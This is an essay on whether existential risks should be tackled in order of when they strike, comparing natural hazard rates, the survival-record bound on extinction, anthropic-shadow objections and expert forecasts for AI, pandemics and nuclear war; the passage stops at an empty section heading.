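# Ordering Existential Risks by Timescale: Should the Earliest Be Removed First?

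## The argument for taking risks in order of time

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another outcome that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, first defined the term as a risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition includes a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if everyone lives, but excludes even a terrible world war if civilisation recovers. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace non-religious thinking about human extinction to the later nineteenth century, but date the academic field to the last two decades.

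Writers on the subject usually sort these risks by origin. Natural risks, which do not arise from human activity, include asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and the explosion of a nearby star. Human-caused risks include nuclear war, extreme climate change, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the scientific literature, makes much the same division but calls the two groups exogenous and endogenous. Disease is hard to classify this way, because a virus can jump from an animal to a person without any laboratory being involved, yet cities and air travel affect how far it spreads. Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford and the author of *The Precipice* (2020), leaves even naturally arising pandemics out of the natural group, as he told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby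 Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Human activity may have raised the danger from such pandemics over time, so humanity's long survival is weaker evidence that the danger is small.

Natural and human-caused risks also seem to differ in timing. Natural catastrophes large enough to threaten the species happen hundreds of thousands or millions of years apart, while the technologies behind the worst human-caused risks already exist or may exist within decades. Many writers conclude that humanity should deal with the human-caused risks first and leave the natural ones to later generations.

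### The premises and the two conclusions

The full argument needs five premises:

1. In any given century, the probability of an existential catastrophe from natural causes is tiny.
2. Over the coming decades, the probability of a human-caused existential catastrophe is much larger.
3. Humanity has limited labour, money and attention for reducing existential risk, and what it spends on one risk it cannot spend on another.
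4. People who live later can deal with the risks that strike later.
5. Nobody will deal with a later risk unless humanity survives the earlier ones.

It seems to follow that present effort should go to the early risks first, and that removing them would give humanity a long period in which to deal with the rest.

One can accept either conclusion and reject the other. If no amount of work could lower the chance of nuclear war, the disappearance of that danger would still give humanity more time, but nobody would have a reason to work on it. If a new human-made danger followed every old one, the early risks might still deserve priority because of their size, but the long quiet period would never come. The conclusion about time therefore depends on the further assumption that total risk falls to a low level once humanity is past the early dangers (the "time of perils" hypothesis).

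Premises 1 to 3, taken alone, have nothing to do with order. They support removing the larger risk rather than the smaller one, other things equal, even if both threatened humanity at the same time. To see what order adds, suppose two dangers each have a one in ten chance of destroying humanity, the first in this century and the second in the next, and the present generation can remove only one of them. If nobody does anything, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Removing either danger raises it to 90%, so at this stage of the argument the order makes no difference.

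The order begins to matter once the next generation can work too. If the present generation removes the first danger, its successors can remove the second, and humanity survives both for certain. If the present generation removes the second danger instead, its successors cannot remove the first afterwards, and the chance of survival stays at 90%. Because the whole gain from working in order comes from the successors' work, the argument depends heavily on premise 4, which is false of any later danger that successors could not stop in the time left to them.

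### Where the argument comes from

Parts of the argument are older than the term "existential risk". In *A choice of catastrophes*, Isaac Asimov (1979) surveyed five classes of possible disasters, which Kirkus Reviews described as running from changes in the whole universe down to the ruin of civilisation. According to the book's abstract, the most imminent disasters are ones that people can prevent, such as nuclear war and pollution.

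Bostrom's 2002 paper supplies premises 1 and 2. He judged that the greatest existential risks "on the time-scale of a couple of centuries or less" come from the activities of advanced technological civilisation. If natural forces have failed to kill our species in hundreds of thousands of years, they are unlikely to do it in the next one or two hundred, whereas humanity has no such record of living with its newest inventions. He cautioned that the record of survival may make nature look safer than it is, because observers could only find themselves on a planet that had escaped sterilisation.

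The paper does recommend leaving one danger, a distant encounter with hostile aliens, to future generations, but on the ground that people today can do nothing about it. Bostrom counted the mapping of near-Earth objects among the cheap measures against lesser risks, and suggested giving it more money rather than postponing work on asteroids.

The astronomer Martin Rees (2003), in *Our final hour*, wrote mainly about the second premise. The subtitle names terror, error and environmental disaster as threats to humankind in this century, and according to the publisher's abstract, humanity has a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the next hundred years. Rees also included a chapter on natural hazards, headed "baseline". In a lecture some ten years later, published in the New Statesman, he said that the yearly danger from asteroids is the same now as it was for the Neanderthals, whereas the hazards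 that humans create "now loom far larger". He was comparing the sizes and trends of the risks, which does not settle which generation should do which work.

A decade after the first paper, Bostrom (2013) argued for something close to premise 4 in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He set aside every danger that would strike after "technological maturity", a stage at which humanity has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly attain. He argued that people today can affect what happens after that stage only by making sure that humanity reaches it in good condition. A mature civilisation would also be harder to destroy, because its space colonies would survive any disaster confined to one planet, it would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and it would have superintelligent advice about what was coming.

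Bostrom compared humanity's present position to that of a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time and drift through space for a very long time, but in between it burns fuel that will soon run out. Hovering to save fuel only postpones the crash, so the better policy is to keep enough thrust to escape Earth's gravity. This version of the argument divides risks by stage of development rather than by date, so an asteroid that arrived before technological maturity would count as an early risk, along with engineered viruses.

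Ord turned these ideas into a strategy. According to a review of his book *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, almost all of it from human-caused risks. Humanity's first task, on his view, is to reach existential security, a lasting condition in which total existential risk is very low. In the passage that the review quotes, Ord writes "The rest can wait", where "the rest" means working out which future would be best and how to achieve it. He does not say there that work on asteroids or supervolcanoes should be postponed. His reasons for favouring early risks over later ones come from separate work on the timing of labour.

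The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short reference entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, states premise 4 most plainly. It argues that only people alive now can act now, while others can address future risks later. Yet it recommends a mixture of work aimed at different periods, partly because later risks might turn out to be larger. The literature therefore contains all the parts of the argument, but these founding texts give little support to a strict rule of addressing the earliest risks first.

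### Three meanings of "timescale"

A person who calls a risk near or far could be referring to any of three quantities. The recurrence interval is the average time between events of a given kind. The arrival date is the earliest time a risk can strike. The lead time is how long before a danger arrives that work against it must begin. Some risks do not have all three.

Bostrom gave a recurrence interval of about half a million years for impacts by asteroids a kilometre or more across. This is an average rate, not a forecast that the next impact is half a million years away. Without further information, an impact is as likely this year as in any other, and the EA Forum entry accordingly describes asteroid risk as spread roughly evenly over time. Asteroid risk is therefore not a later risk, since each century carries its own share and later generations can deal only with theirs. Neglecting the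 present century's share could be justified by its small size (premise 1), but not by premise 4.

Astronomers can partly replace the long-run rate of impacts with predictions of when particular asteroids might hit. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that astronomers have identified the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and cite a chance of 1 in 120,000 that one hits Earth in the coming century. Bostrom's long-run rate, which uses no knowledge of particular asteroids, would give about 1 in 5,000. Bostrom thought that a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting an approaching body if people detected the body in time. But Wiblin and colleagues, listing facts from Ord's book, say that no deflection method devised so far would work on an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction. For an asteroid of that size, the lead time would have to be long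 enough to invent a method.

The brightening Sun suits premise 4 better than any other case. It will make Earth uninhabitable only once, so it has an arrival date and no recurrence interval. Bostrom puts that date perhaps a billion years away, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins write of several billion. On either estimate, the chance that it ends humanity this century is effectively zero, and even if adapting or leaving took a hundred thousand years, people could start in the very distant future and still finish early.

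A dangerous invention poses no risk before it exists. In 2024, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins recount, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. The group feared that such bacteria would resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. We can't calculate a recurrence interval for this risk because there are no past events to average. Unlike the timing of the threats from the asteroid and the Sun, the date when mirror bacteria might arrive is unknown and depends partly on what people decide to do. If their release would be irreversible, prevention has to begin before they exist.

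### From a rate to a probability

Comparing a recurrence interval with a risk per century requires a conversion. Suppose that events of some kind happen independently of one another at a constant average rate of *r* per year, where *r* is 1 divided by the recurrence interval. The chance of getting through a very short stretch of time *dt* without an event is 1 − *r* × *dt*. Multiplying these chances together over *t* years gives exp(−*rt*), the chance of no event in the whole period, and so

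P(at least one event within *t* years) = 1 − exp(−*rt*).

For an event with a million-year recurrence interval, *r* is 0.000001 per year, so the formula gives a chance of 1 − exp(−0.0001), or about 1 in 10,000, over a century. When *rt* is this small, the chance is almost exactly *rt*, so dividing a hundred years by the recurrence interval is good enough. This shortcut fails for longer periods. Over a million years it gives 100%, but the chance of at least one event is about 63%. Under a constant rate, an event also never becomes overdue, so after half a million years without one, the chance for the next century is still about 1 in 10,000.

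The same formula turns yearly rates into risks per century. Bostrom cites the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. That comes to 9.5% over a hundred years.

If Ord's risk of one in six per century came from a constant annual rate *r*, then exp(−100*r*) would be 5/6. That makes *r* about 0.0018 per year and the average wait for a catastrophe 1/*r*, or roughly 550 years. The chance of catastrophe would take about 380 years to reach one half. Ord does not expect the rate to stay constant. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the risk will go higher, or that humanity will fail or bring it down, and that the present period can last only "a handful of centuries". Still, a constant risk of one in six per century implies an average wait of centuries, so "decades" in premise 2 has to refer to when the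 danger begins.

Exposure to a future danger begins when the danger arrives. Suppose a technology will first exist sixty years from now and will then carry a risk of 0.1% a year. Humanity would face it for only forty years of the coming century, so the formula gives a risk of 3.9%. A danger that exists today and carries a risk of 0.04% a year gives the same result. The two dangers therefore have the same estimate for "the next hundred years", although the first leaves sixty years to prepare and the second leaves none.

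## How small the natural risks are

The main evidence for the first premise, that natural causes have only a tiny chance of ending humanity in any given century, is how long humans have already survived. Bostrom made this argument informally in 2002, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) quantified it in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They could not estimate the risk by counting past cases, because humans have never gone extinct. Adding up the dangers from asteroids, volcanoes and so on would miss hazards scientists have not yet discovered. Using humanity's survival time avoids both problems, since our ancestors had to live through every natural hazard, known or unknown.

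### What the survival record rules out

The calculation uses the same constant-rate model as before. If *r* is the yearly rate of extinction from natural causes, the chance of lasting at least *t* years is exp(−*rt*). Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 195,000 years ago, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues round to 200,000. We can then calculate the chance of surviving that long for different values of *r*. A rate of 1 in a million a year gives an 82% chance. A rate of 1 in 10,000 a year gives exp(−20), or about 1 in 500 million.

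The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare the likelihood of each rate with that of a very low one, 1 in 100 million a year, under which survival was almost certain. This relative likelihood is approximately exp(−*rt*), so it drops to a level *L* when *r* = ln(1/*L*)/*t*. For 200,000 years, *r* is about 1 in 87,000 a year when *L* = 0.1 and about 1 in 14,000 a year when *L* is one in a million.

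Because *t* is in the denominator, a longer record gives a lower threshold. The table shows the results for four possible starting points of the human record, with each yearly rate converted into a risk per century.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Rate with relative likelihood 1 in 10 | Rate with relative likelihood 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year; 0.12% a century | 1 in 14,000 a year; 0.69% a century |
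| Modern humans (Moroccan fossil) | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 a year; 0.07% a century | 1 in 23,000 a year; 0.44% a century |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 a year; 0.04% a century | 1 in 43,000 a year; 0.23% a century |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 a year; 0.012% a century | 1 in 140,000 a year; 0.07% a century |

Even the highest of these figures, 0.69% a century, is about one twenty-fourth of Ord's one in six for all causes together.

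A relative likelihood of one in ten means that if the true rate were as high as 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had about a 10% chance of lasting this long. It does not mean there is a 10% probability that the rate is that high. That probability also depends on how plausible each rate seemed beforehand. Someone who first thought 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 100 million equally plausible would end up favouring the lower rate by ten to one, but someone who began ten to one in favour of the higher rate would end up undecided. To end up undecided about a rate of 1 in 14,000, someone would have to begin a million to one in its favour. This is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call it "almost guaranteed" that the risk is below 1 in 14,000 and only "likely" that it is below 1 in 87,000.

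The two-million-year record in the genus row puts an upper limit on the risk that the whole genus dies out, which may be lower than the risk to a single species in it. *Homo erectus*, for example, died out while the genus survived.

The calculation holds even if the rate varied in the past, because it limits the average rate over the whole period. Applying the bound to the present requires that natural risks have not risen. If a larger population, wider habitats and better technology have made people safer from nature, today's risk is further below the bound.

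### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, took up Bostrom's earlier warning that survivors will always find a record of survival. If human evolution had needed ten million years without an asteroid impact, all humans would find no impacts in the ten million years before them, however common impacts were. Later writers call the histories that nobody could live to observe the "anthropic shadow". *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) used a simple model to argue that this effect tends to make people underestimate catastrophic risks.

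Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the objection matters. They supposed that *Homo sapiens* could not date fossils and reason about extinction until some further step had occurred, such as the origin of language or science. They then recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate, given that humans reached this stage, which they call "observerhood", before dying out. Because the result depends on how long observerhood takes to reach, they tried four models of that time.

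In the simplest model, observerhood arises by chance at a constant rate, as it might if language came from a single mutation. The correction is small even if the average wait is far longer than the age of the universe. In that limit, the relative likelihood of a rate *r* rises from exp(−*rt*) to (1 + *rt*)exp(−*rt*). This moves the one-in-a-million threshold from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000 a year, and the one-in-ten threshold from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

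The correction is small because, if extinctions were frequent, only species that developed quickly would produce observers. Suppose that species typically die out after 1,000 years and typically take a million years to develop observers. The few that develop them before dying out would do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their observers would look back on a short history. A species with a 200,000-year history can therefore still conclude that its extinction rate is low.

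The second model lets the chance of observers appearing rise over time, for instance as populations grow, and the third requires several steps in sequence. Both give results much like the first model's unless the rise is very steep or there are very many steps. To make a 200,000-year survival record unsurprising at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had to assume sixteen steps or a comparably steep rise. Either assumption puts the chance of observers appearing within the first 10,000 years below one in a trillion.

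Only the fourth model completely defeats the bound. It assumes that observerhood takes a fixed time τ, so the likelihood becomes exp(−*r*(*t* − τ)). Everyone who can ask the question has already got through the first τ years, so only the years since then count as evidence. If τ were 195,000 years, just 5,000 years would count, and the one-in-a-million threshold would rise to about 1 in 360 a year, or 24% a century. If τ were the full 200,000 years, the record would provide no information.

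Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this model implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, it requires humanity to have survived 200,000 years by luck (they put the chance at 1 in 200 million, though exp(−20) is nearer 1 in 500 million). Someone who accepts such an unlikely event has little reason to insist that observers could never have appeared early. Archaeology also suggests that the timing was flexible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

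In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the bound needs no correction even under the fixed-time model. Thomas points out that the corrected calculation starts from the assumption that humans became observers before dying out, and only then considers what the long record adds. But if becoming observers takes 200,000 years, the fact that humans did so is itself evidence that extinction is rare. The full evidence is that humans have survived until now and have become observers. Its probability is exp(−*rt*) multiplied by the chance that humans, having survived this long, would have become observers. That chance is the same for every value of *r*, so it cancels when we compare rates, which leaves the original thresholds unchanged.

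Thomas imagines a Martian, whose own planet is in no danger, studying the history of Earth. She would surely treat humanity's 200,000 years of survival as evidence that the extinction rate is low. An Earthling has the same evidence, plus the knowledge that "I am the Earthling", which is irrelevant to how often volcanoes erupt.

Thomas also explains why the shadow can look so large. Suppose that a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period and that life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Among histories in which life survives, eruptions occur in only 0.05/0.55 of the periods, or 1 in 11, so survivors relying on their own record would seem to underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. However, life would have only about a 1 in 156,000 chance of lasting twenty such periods, against 18% if the true chance of an eruption were 1 in 11. The length of the record alone is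 therefore strong evidence against the higher figure, and Thomas shows that this evidence cancels the bias in the eruption count.

Thomas's argument assumes that people should match their confidence to known chances even when the event affects how many observers will ever exist. Some theories of self-locating belief reject this, as he acknowledges. If Thomas is right, the bound needs no correction, and if he is wrong, the correction is usually less than a factor of two, except under models that make early observers almost impossible.

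### Checking the bound against other species and single hazards

Other species provide a check that depends little on the conditions human observers need. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 0.018% a century. The median hominin species lasted some 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. At a constant extinction rate, those lifetimes correspond to risks of roughly 0.011% and 0.007% a century. All these figures are far below the bound from our own species' record.

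As a further check, the next table gives the average interval between events for particular hazards, and the chance of at least one event in a century. It does not cover whether anyone would survive.

| Event | Average interval | Chance per century | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eruption of 1,000 cubic kilometres or more | 17,000 years | 1 in 170 | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues |
| Eruption on the scale of Toba | 60,000 to 6 million years | 1 in 600 to 1 in 60,000 | ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins |
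| Impact of an asteroid over 1 km | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues |
| Impact of an asteroid over 5 km | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues |
| Flood basalt | 20 to 30 million years | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 300,000 | ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins |
| Nearby stellar explosion | 250 to 500 million years | 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 5 million | ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins |

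The asteroid rows give long-run rates, which sky surveys can improve on. According to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), astronomers had found 874 near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, with about 50 left to find. If none of the known ones will hit Earth this century, the remaining risk comes from the undiscovered 5%, which makes it 5% of 1 in 5,000, or 1 in 100,000. That is close to the 1 in 120,000 that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite.

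Coverage of smaller asteroids is much poorer. Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, said in February 2026 that the agency had located only about 40% of some 25,000 asteroids more than 140 metres across (The Washington Times, 2026). The Vera C. Rubin Observatory should raise the known share of near-Earth objects this large from 40% to 70%, according to *The powerful new Rubin Observatory just found 11,000 new asteroids*. Its ten-year survey had only just begun in July 2026 (European Space Agency, *Newsletter July 2026*). The objects still missing are mostly of a size that could destroy a city, so finding them will do little to change the estimated risk of extinction.

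Volcanoes are the hardest case for the bound. Geologists used to estimate that eruptions of 1,000 cubic kilometres or more happened about every 1.1 million years, but a 2018 analysis cut that to 17,000 years. If every such eruption killed everyone, the extinction rate would be five times the one-in-ten threshold for our species. But people have lived through several of them. The largest in the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, once seemed to have nearly wiped out humanity. Later evidence suggests its effects were milder. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, most other great apes show no collapse in numbers at the time, and a 2021 climate model simulated less than 4°C of cooling in the parts of Africa where people lived. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause human extinction.

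Flood basalts are vast outpourings of lava that continue for hundreds of thousands of years, and they probably played a significant part in three of the five great mass extinctions. Stellar explosions could strip away much of the ozone layer. Even if every flood basalt, nearby stellar explosion and impact of an asteroid over 5 km killed everyone, the chance of extinction from these hazards would be at most about 1 in 45,000 per century. That is about a fifth of the lowest threshold from the survival record, 1 in 8,700. However, the survival record also covers hazards that nobody has thought of, which this estimate leaves out.

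### Does the record apply to a modern civilisation?

In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argues that humanity's long survival is weak evidence of how dangerous natural hazards are today. He argues that the hazards may have stayed much the same while the population they strike has changed completely. For nearly all of the past 200,000 years, people had no power grids, global supply chains or nuclear weapons.

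Baum's most direct example is disease, which Ord leaves out of the natural group. A germ that once killed a single isolated group, leaving no trace for archaeologists, could now spread worldwide, so he thinks the record is compatible with a high present risk of extinction from natural pandemics. In other examples, the danger comes from weapons. A small asteroid that would have harmed few people in the Stone Age could now set off a nuclear war by mistake. Baum has documented seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space struck the Earth and prompted some kind of military reaction. In 1967, a solar storm disrupted an American early-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack.

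Baum concedes that the record is good evidence against any frequent natural hazard that nobody could survive. He classes only stellar explosions as unsurvivable, and agrees that they are exceptionally rare. He does not calculate how large the other risks are, and he describes his conclusions about them as tentative.

The best reply comes from the paper he criticises. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues restrict their bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and then show what follows if modern conditions have made one worse. If natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the danger at least fourteenfold, since the purely natural rate is below 1 in 14,000. When conditions multiply a risk by *k*, they account for a share 1 − 1/*k* of it, which is 93% for *k* = 14. Any natural risk more than twice the bound must therefore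 come mostly from human activity.

This reply successfully defends the first premise as a claim about nature alone, but it does not show that modern conditions have made little difference to the risk. Nobody has measured how much those conditions multiply it. There is some reason to doubt that the multiplier is enormous for disease, at least, because ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins found no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the primary cause of human extinction, though they think one could contribute.

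The reply also weakens the case for postponing work on natural hazards. The fragility exists now, so a solar storm that could trigger a nuclear war is an early danger even though the storm is natural. Baum would drop the division between natural and human-caused risks and work on measures that help against both, such as hardened infrastructure, local self-sufficiency and contingency plans. One can keep the division for estimating risks and still agree that it is a poor guide to which work can wait.

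### Disasters short of extinction

The first premise covers the permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, but the survival record only puts an upper limit on the rate of extinction. Civilisation in any form is about 10,000 years old, and the present global one is far younger. A disaster that would ruin cities but leave scattered farmers alive could have happened many times in prehistory, before there were any cities.

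Natural disasters too small to cause extinction are much more frequent. Baum cites estimates that a solar storm as strong as the Carrington event of 1859, which disrupted telegraph systems, comes about once in 100, 150 or 500 years. That puts the chance of one in a given century between 18% and 63%. Studies estimate that such a storm today could cause up to trillions of dollars in damage, with recovery taking several years, but they do not suggest that civilisation would collapse. Stronger storms hit in 660 BCE, 775 and 994, and researchers have paid less attention to what one of those would do today. Baum also cites a yearly chance of 1.6% for pandemics that kill at least 0.1% of the world's population, which comes to 80% over a century.

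The ranking of risks can change completely when writers switch between these levels of harm. In *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, a book review for *The Spectator*, Poole (2025) counts a catastrophe as existential if it could cause extinction "or at least a very bad few decades for billions of people". He judges solar storms, supervolcanoes and several other threats to be much more dangerous than AI. A solar storm may deserve a high place under his definition, but his ranking doesn't conflict with the claim that extinction from natural causes is very unlikely.

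To compare catastrophes with extinction, Baum gives each one a weight equal to the expected long-term loss it causes, divided by the loss from extinction. Suppose, very pessimistically, that every eruption in the 17,000-year class brought down civilisation. If collapse had a weight of 0.01, the 1 in 170 chance per century would count as much as a 1 in 17,000 chance of extinction, and with a weight of 0.1, as much as a 1 in 1,700 chance. Either figure is larger than the combined chance of the flood basalts, stellar explosions and large impacts above, so volcanoes would rank first among the natural risks. Even 1 in 1,700 would be far below Ord's estimate for human-caused risks.

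Nobody knows the right weight. Bostrom and Ord think that survivors of a collapse would very probably rebuild, which would make the weight small, while Baum and others are less optimistic about recovery. For someone who cares mainly about people alive in the next few decades, recovery matters much less, and a disaster that killed half of humanity would have a weight of about 0.5. On that view, frequent natural disasters could deserve attention now even if none threatens the species.

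## How large and how near the human-caused risks are

The argument's second premise is that human-caused risk over the coming decades is much larger than natural risk. The survival record is little help in testing this, because people have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years. When the earlier calculation is applied to that period, the yearly extinction rate with a relative likelihood of 1 in 10 is ln(10)/81, or about 2.8%. That comes to a 94% risk per century, against 0.12% for natural risk at the same threshold. Surviving the nuclear age so far is compatible with almost any level of danger, and advanced AI has no comparable record. Estimates of human-caused risk therefore rest heavily on judgement, so it matters who made them and how.

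### What people have estimated

Ord gave the best-known estimates in *The Precipice*. He put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with humanity's), 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He also estimated 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-caused dangers and 1 in 50 for a mixed group that includes permanent dystopias and nanotechnology. He put natural risks other than pandemics at about 1 in 10,000 in total, and all risks combined at 1 in 6.

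These estimates are personal judgements, and Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not expect his book's evidence to compel readers to accept them. He puts the AI risk at 10% because he thinks there is about a 50% chance that people will build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. His figure for engineered pandemics is over 300 times his figure for natural ones because a weapons programme or a cult could try to design a disease that kills everyone, whereas evolution favours deadliness only when it helps a germ spread.

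Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 already assumes that people will respond to the dangers. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring them, his estimate would be about 1 in 3. He also dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, so a collapse in 2200 that became unavoidable in 2090 would count towards this century's risk.

Ord gave no new numbers in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, because he had usually rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed by that much. He said climate risk had fallen, since emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered and the most extreme estimates of warming had become less likely. He said nuclear risk had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He saw no clear direction for the risks from pandemics or AI.

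An earlier survey produced a similar total. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at an Oxford conference on such risks for their best guesses of the chance of human extinction before 2100. The median was 19%. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero, and expected cognitive biases to affect the answers they counted.

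The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a more careful attempt. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were mostly specialists in relevant fields. Participants first forecast alone, then exchanged arguments in teams, with prizes for good written reasoning. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the institute rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

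According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist in its forecasting tournament gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

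| Risk | Ord, next 100 years | Sandberg and Bostrom, by 2100 | Superforecasters, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 5% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% | 0.074% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural risks | 0.01% | not asked | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 19% | 1% |

Ord's estimates differ from the superforecasters' partly because he includes permanent collapse and dystopia and covers a period twenty years longer. Both rank AI as the greatest risk, followed by nuclear war and then natural risks, but Ord makes AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters make it five times as dangerous. Hadshar's statement that the two agree on the ratios between these risks is therefore only roughly true. Ord and the superforecasters also disagree about whether engineered pandemics are worse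 than nuclear war.

More recent surveys have focused on AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something equally bad. In February 2026, 59 attendees of one event who agreed to share their answers gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. A group that small, from a single event, can't represent the field.

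### When the dangers begin

A total risk estimate for the whole century does not show when the danger would occur. Nuclear war could happen today. The world has about 12,500 nuclear warheads, down from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s. The effects of using them are less certain. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one team of modellers who estimate that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill over 5 billion people. They also cite a second team, whose models predict much less soot in the atmosphere and therefore less severe effects.

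Ord knows of no scientifically established way for a nuclear war with current arsenals to cause extinction, but he expects the arsenals to grow. So a war that killed billions could happen now, but much of the extinction risk may come later. The superforecasters' estimates fit this pattern, with a 0.001% chance of nuclear extinction by 2030 and 0.074% by 2100. The 2100 figure is about eight times what it would be if the yearly risk stayed at the level implied by the 2030 figure.

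Some of the technology needed to engineer a pandemic already exists. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) describes an experiment showing that scientists could modify mousepox, a virus of mice, to kill every infected animal and defeat a vaccine. Rabies is almost always fatal without treatment, and the 1918 flu reached nearly every human community, but no known disease combines the worst levels of lethality, spread and resistance to treatment. Advances in biotechnology might allow someone to make one that does. Nobody knows when this might become possible, but the cost and expertise required are falling.

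AI progress has moved faster than the tournament's participants expected. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 questions whose answers were known. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Respondents to the February 2026 survey gave a median date of 2033 for AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. An early arrival would expose people to the technology for more of this century, though it is not evidence that the technology would be lethal.

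After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that human-level AI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with their earlier 0.225% for extinction from AI. Hadshar treats this as a more than fourfold increase. But the new question, as she quotes it, was about human extinction with no cause specified, and superforecasters' median for all causes was already 1%. The effect of timing on their estimates could therefore be much smaller than a fourfold increase suggests.

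The superforecasters also thought most of the risk from AI was well in the future. They gave it a 0.0001% chance of causing extinction by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. For natural risks other than disease, they gave 0.0004%, 0.0014% and 0.0043%, which rise roughly in proportion to time, as they would if the yearly risk were constant. These natural risks are four times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but by 2050 the estimate for AI is about twenty times higher than theirs. The superforecasters' estimate for all causes, however, is already 25 times the natural figure by 2030.

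Some human-caused risks may be much further off. Estimates from 2008 gave weapons made with molecular nanotechnology a 5% chance of causing extinction, tied with AI for the highest of any cause. In 2025, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins still list manufacturing with atomic precision among technologies that exist only in theory. They think technologies nobody has developed yet may plausibly pose the greatest direct risk. Ord's entries for unforeseen and miscellaneous dangers make up over a quarter of the sum of his human-caused estimates, and most of that share comes from dangers with no estimated arrival date. These dangers add to the size of human-caused risk, but nobody can yet place them in an ordering by time.

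### Reasons to think the estimates are too high

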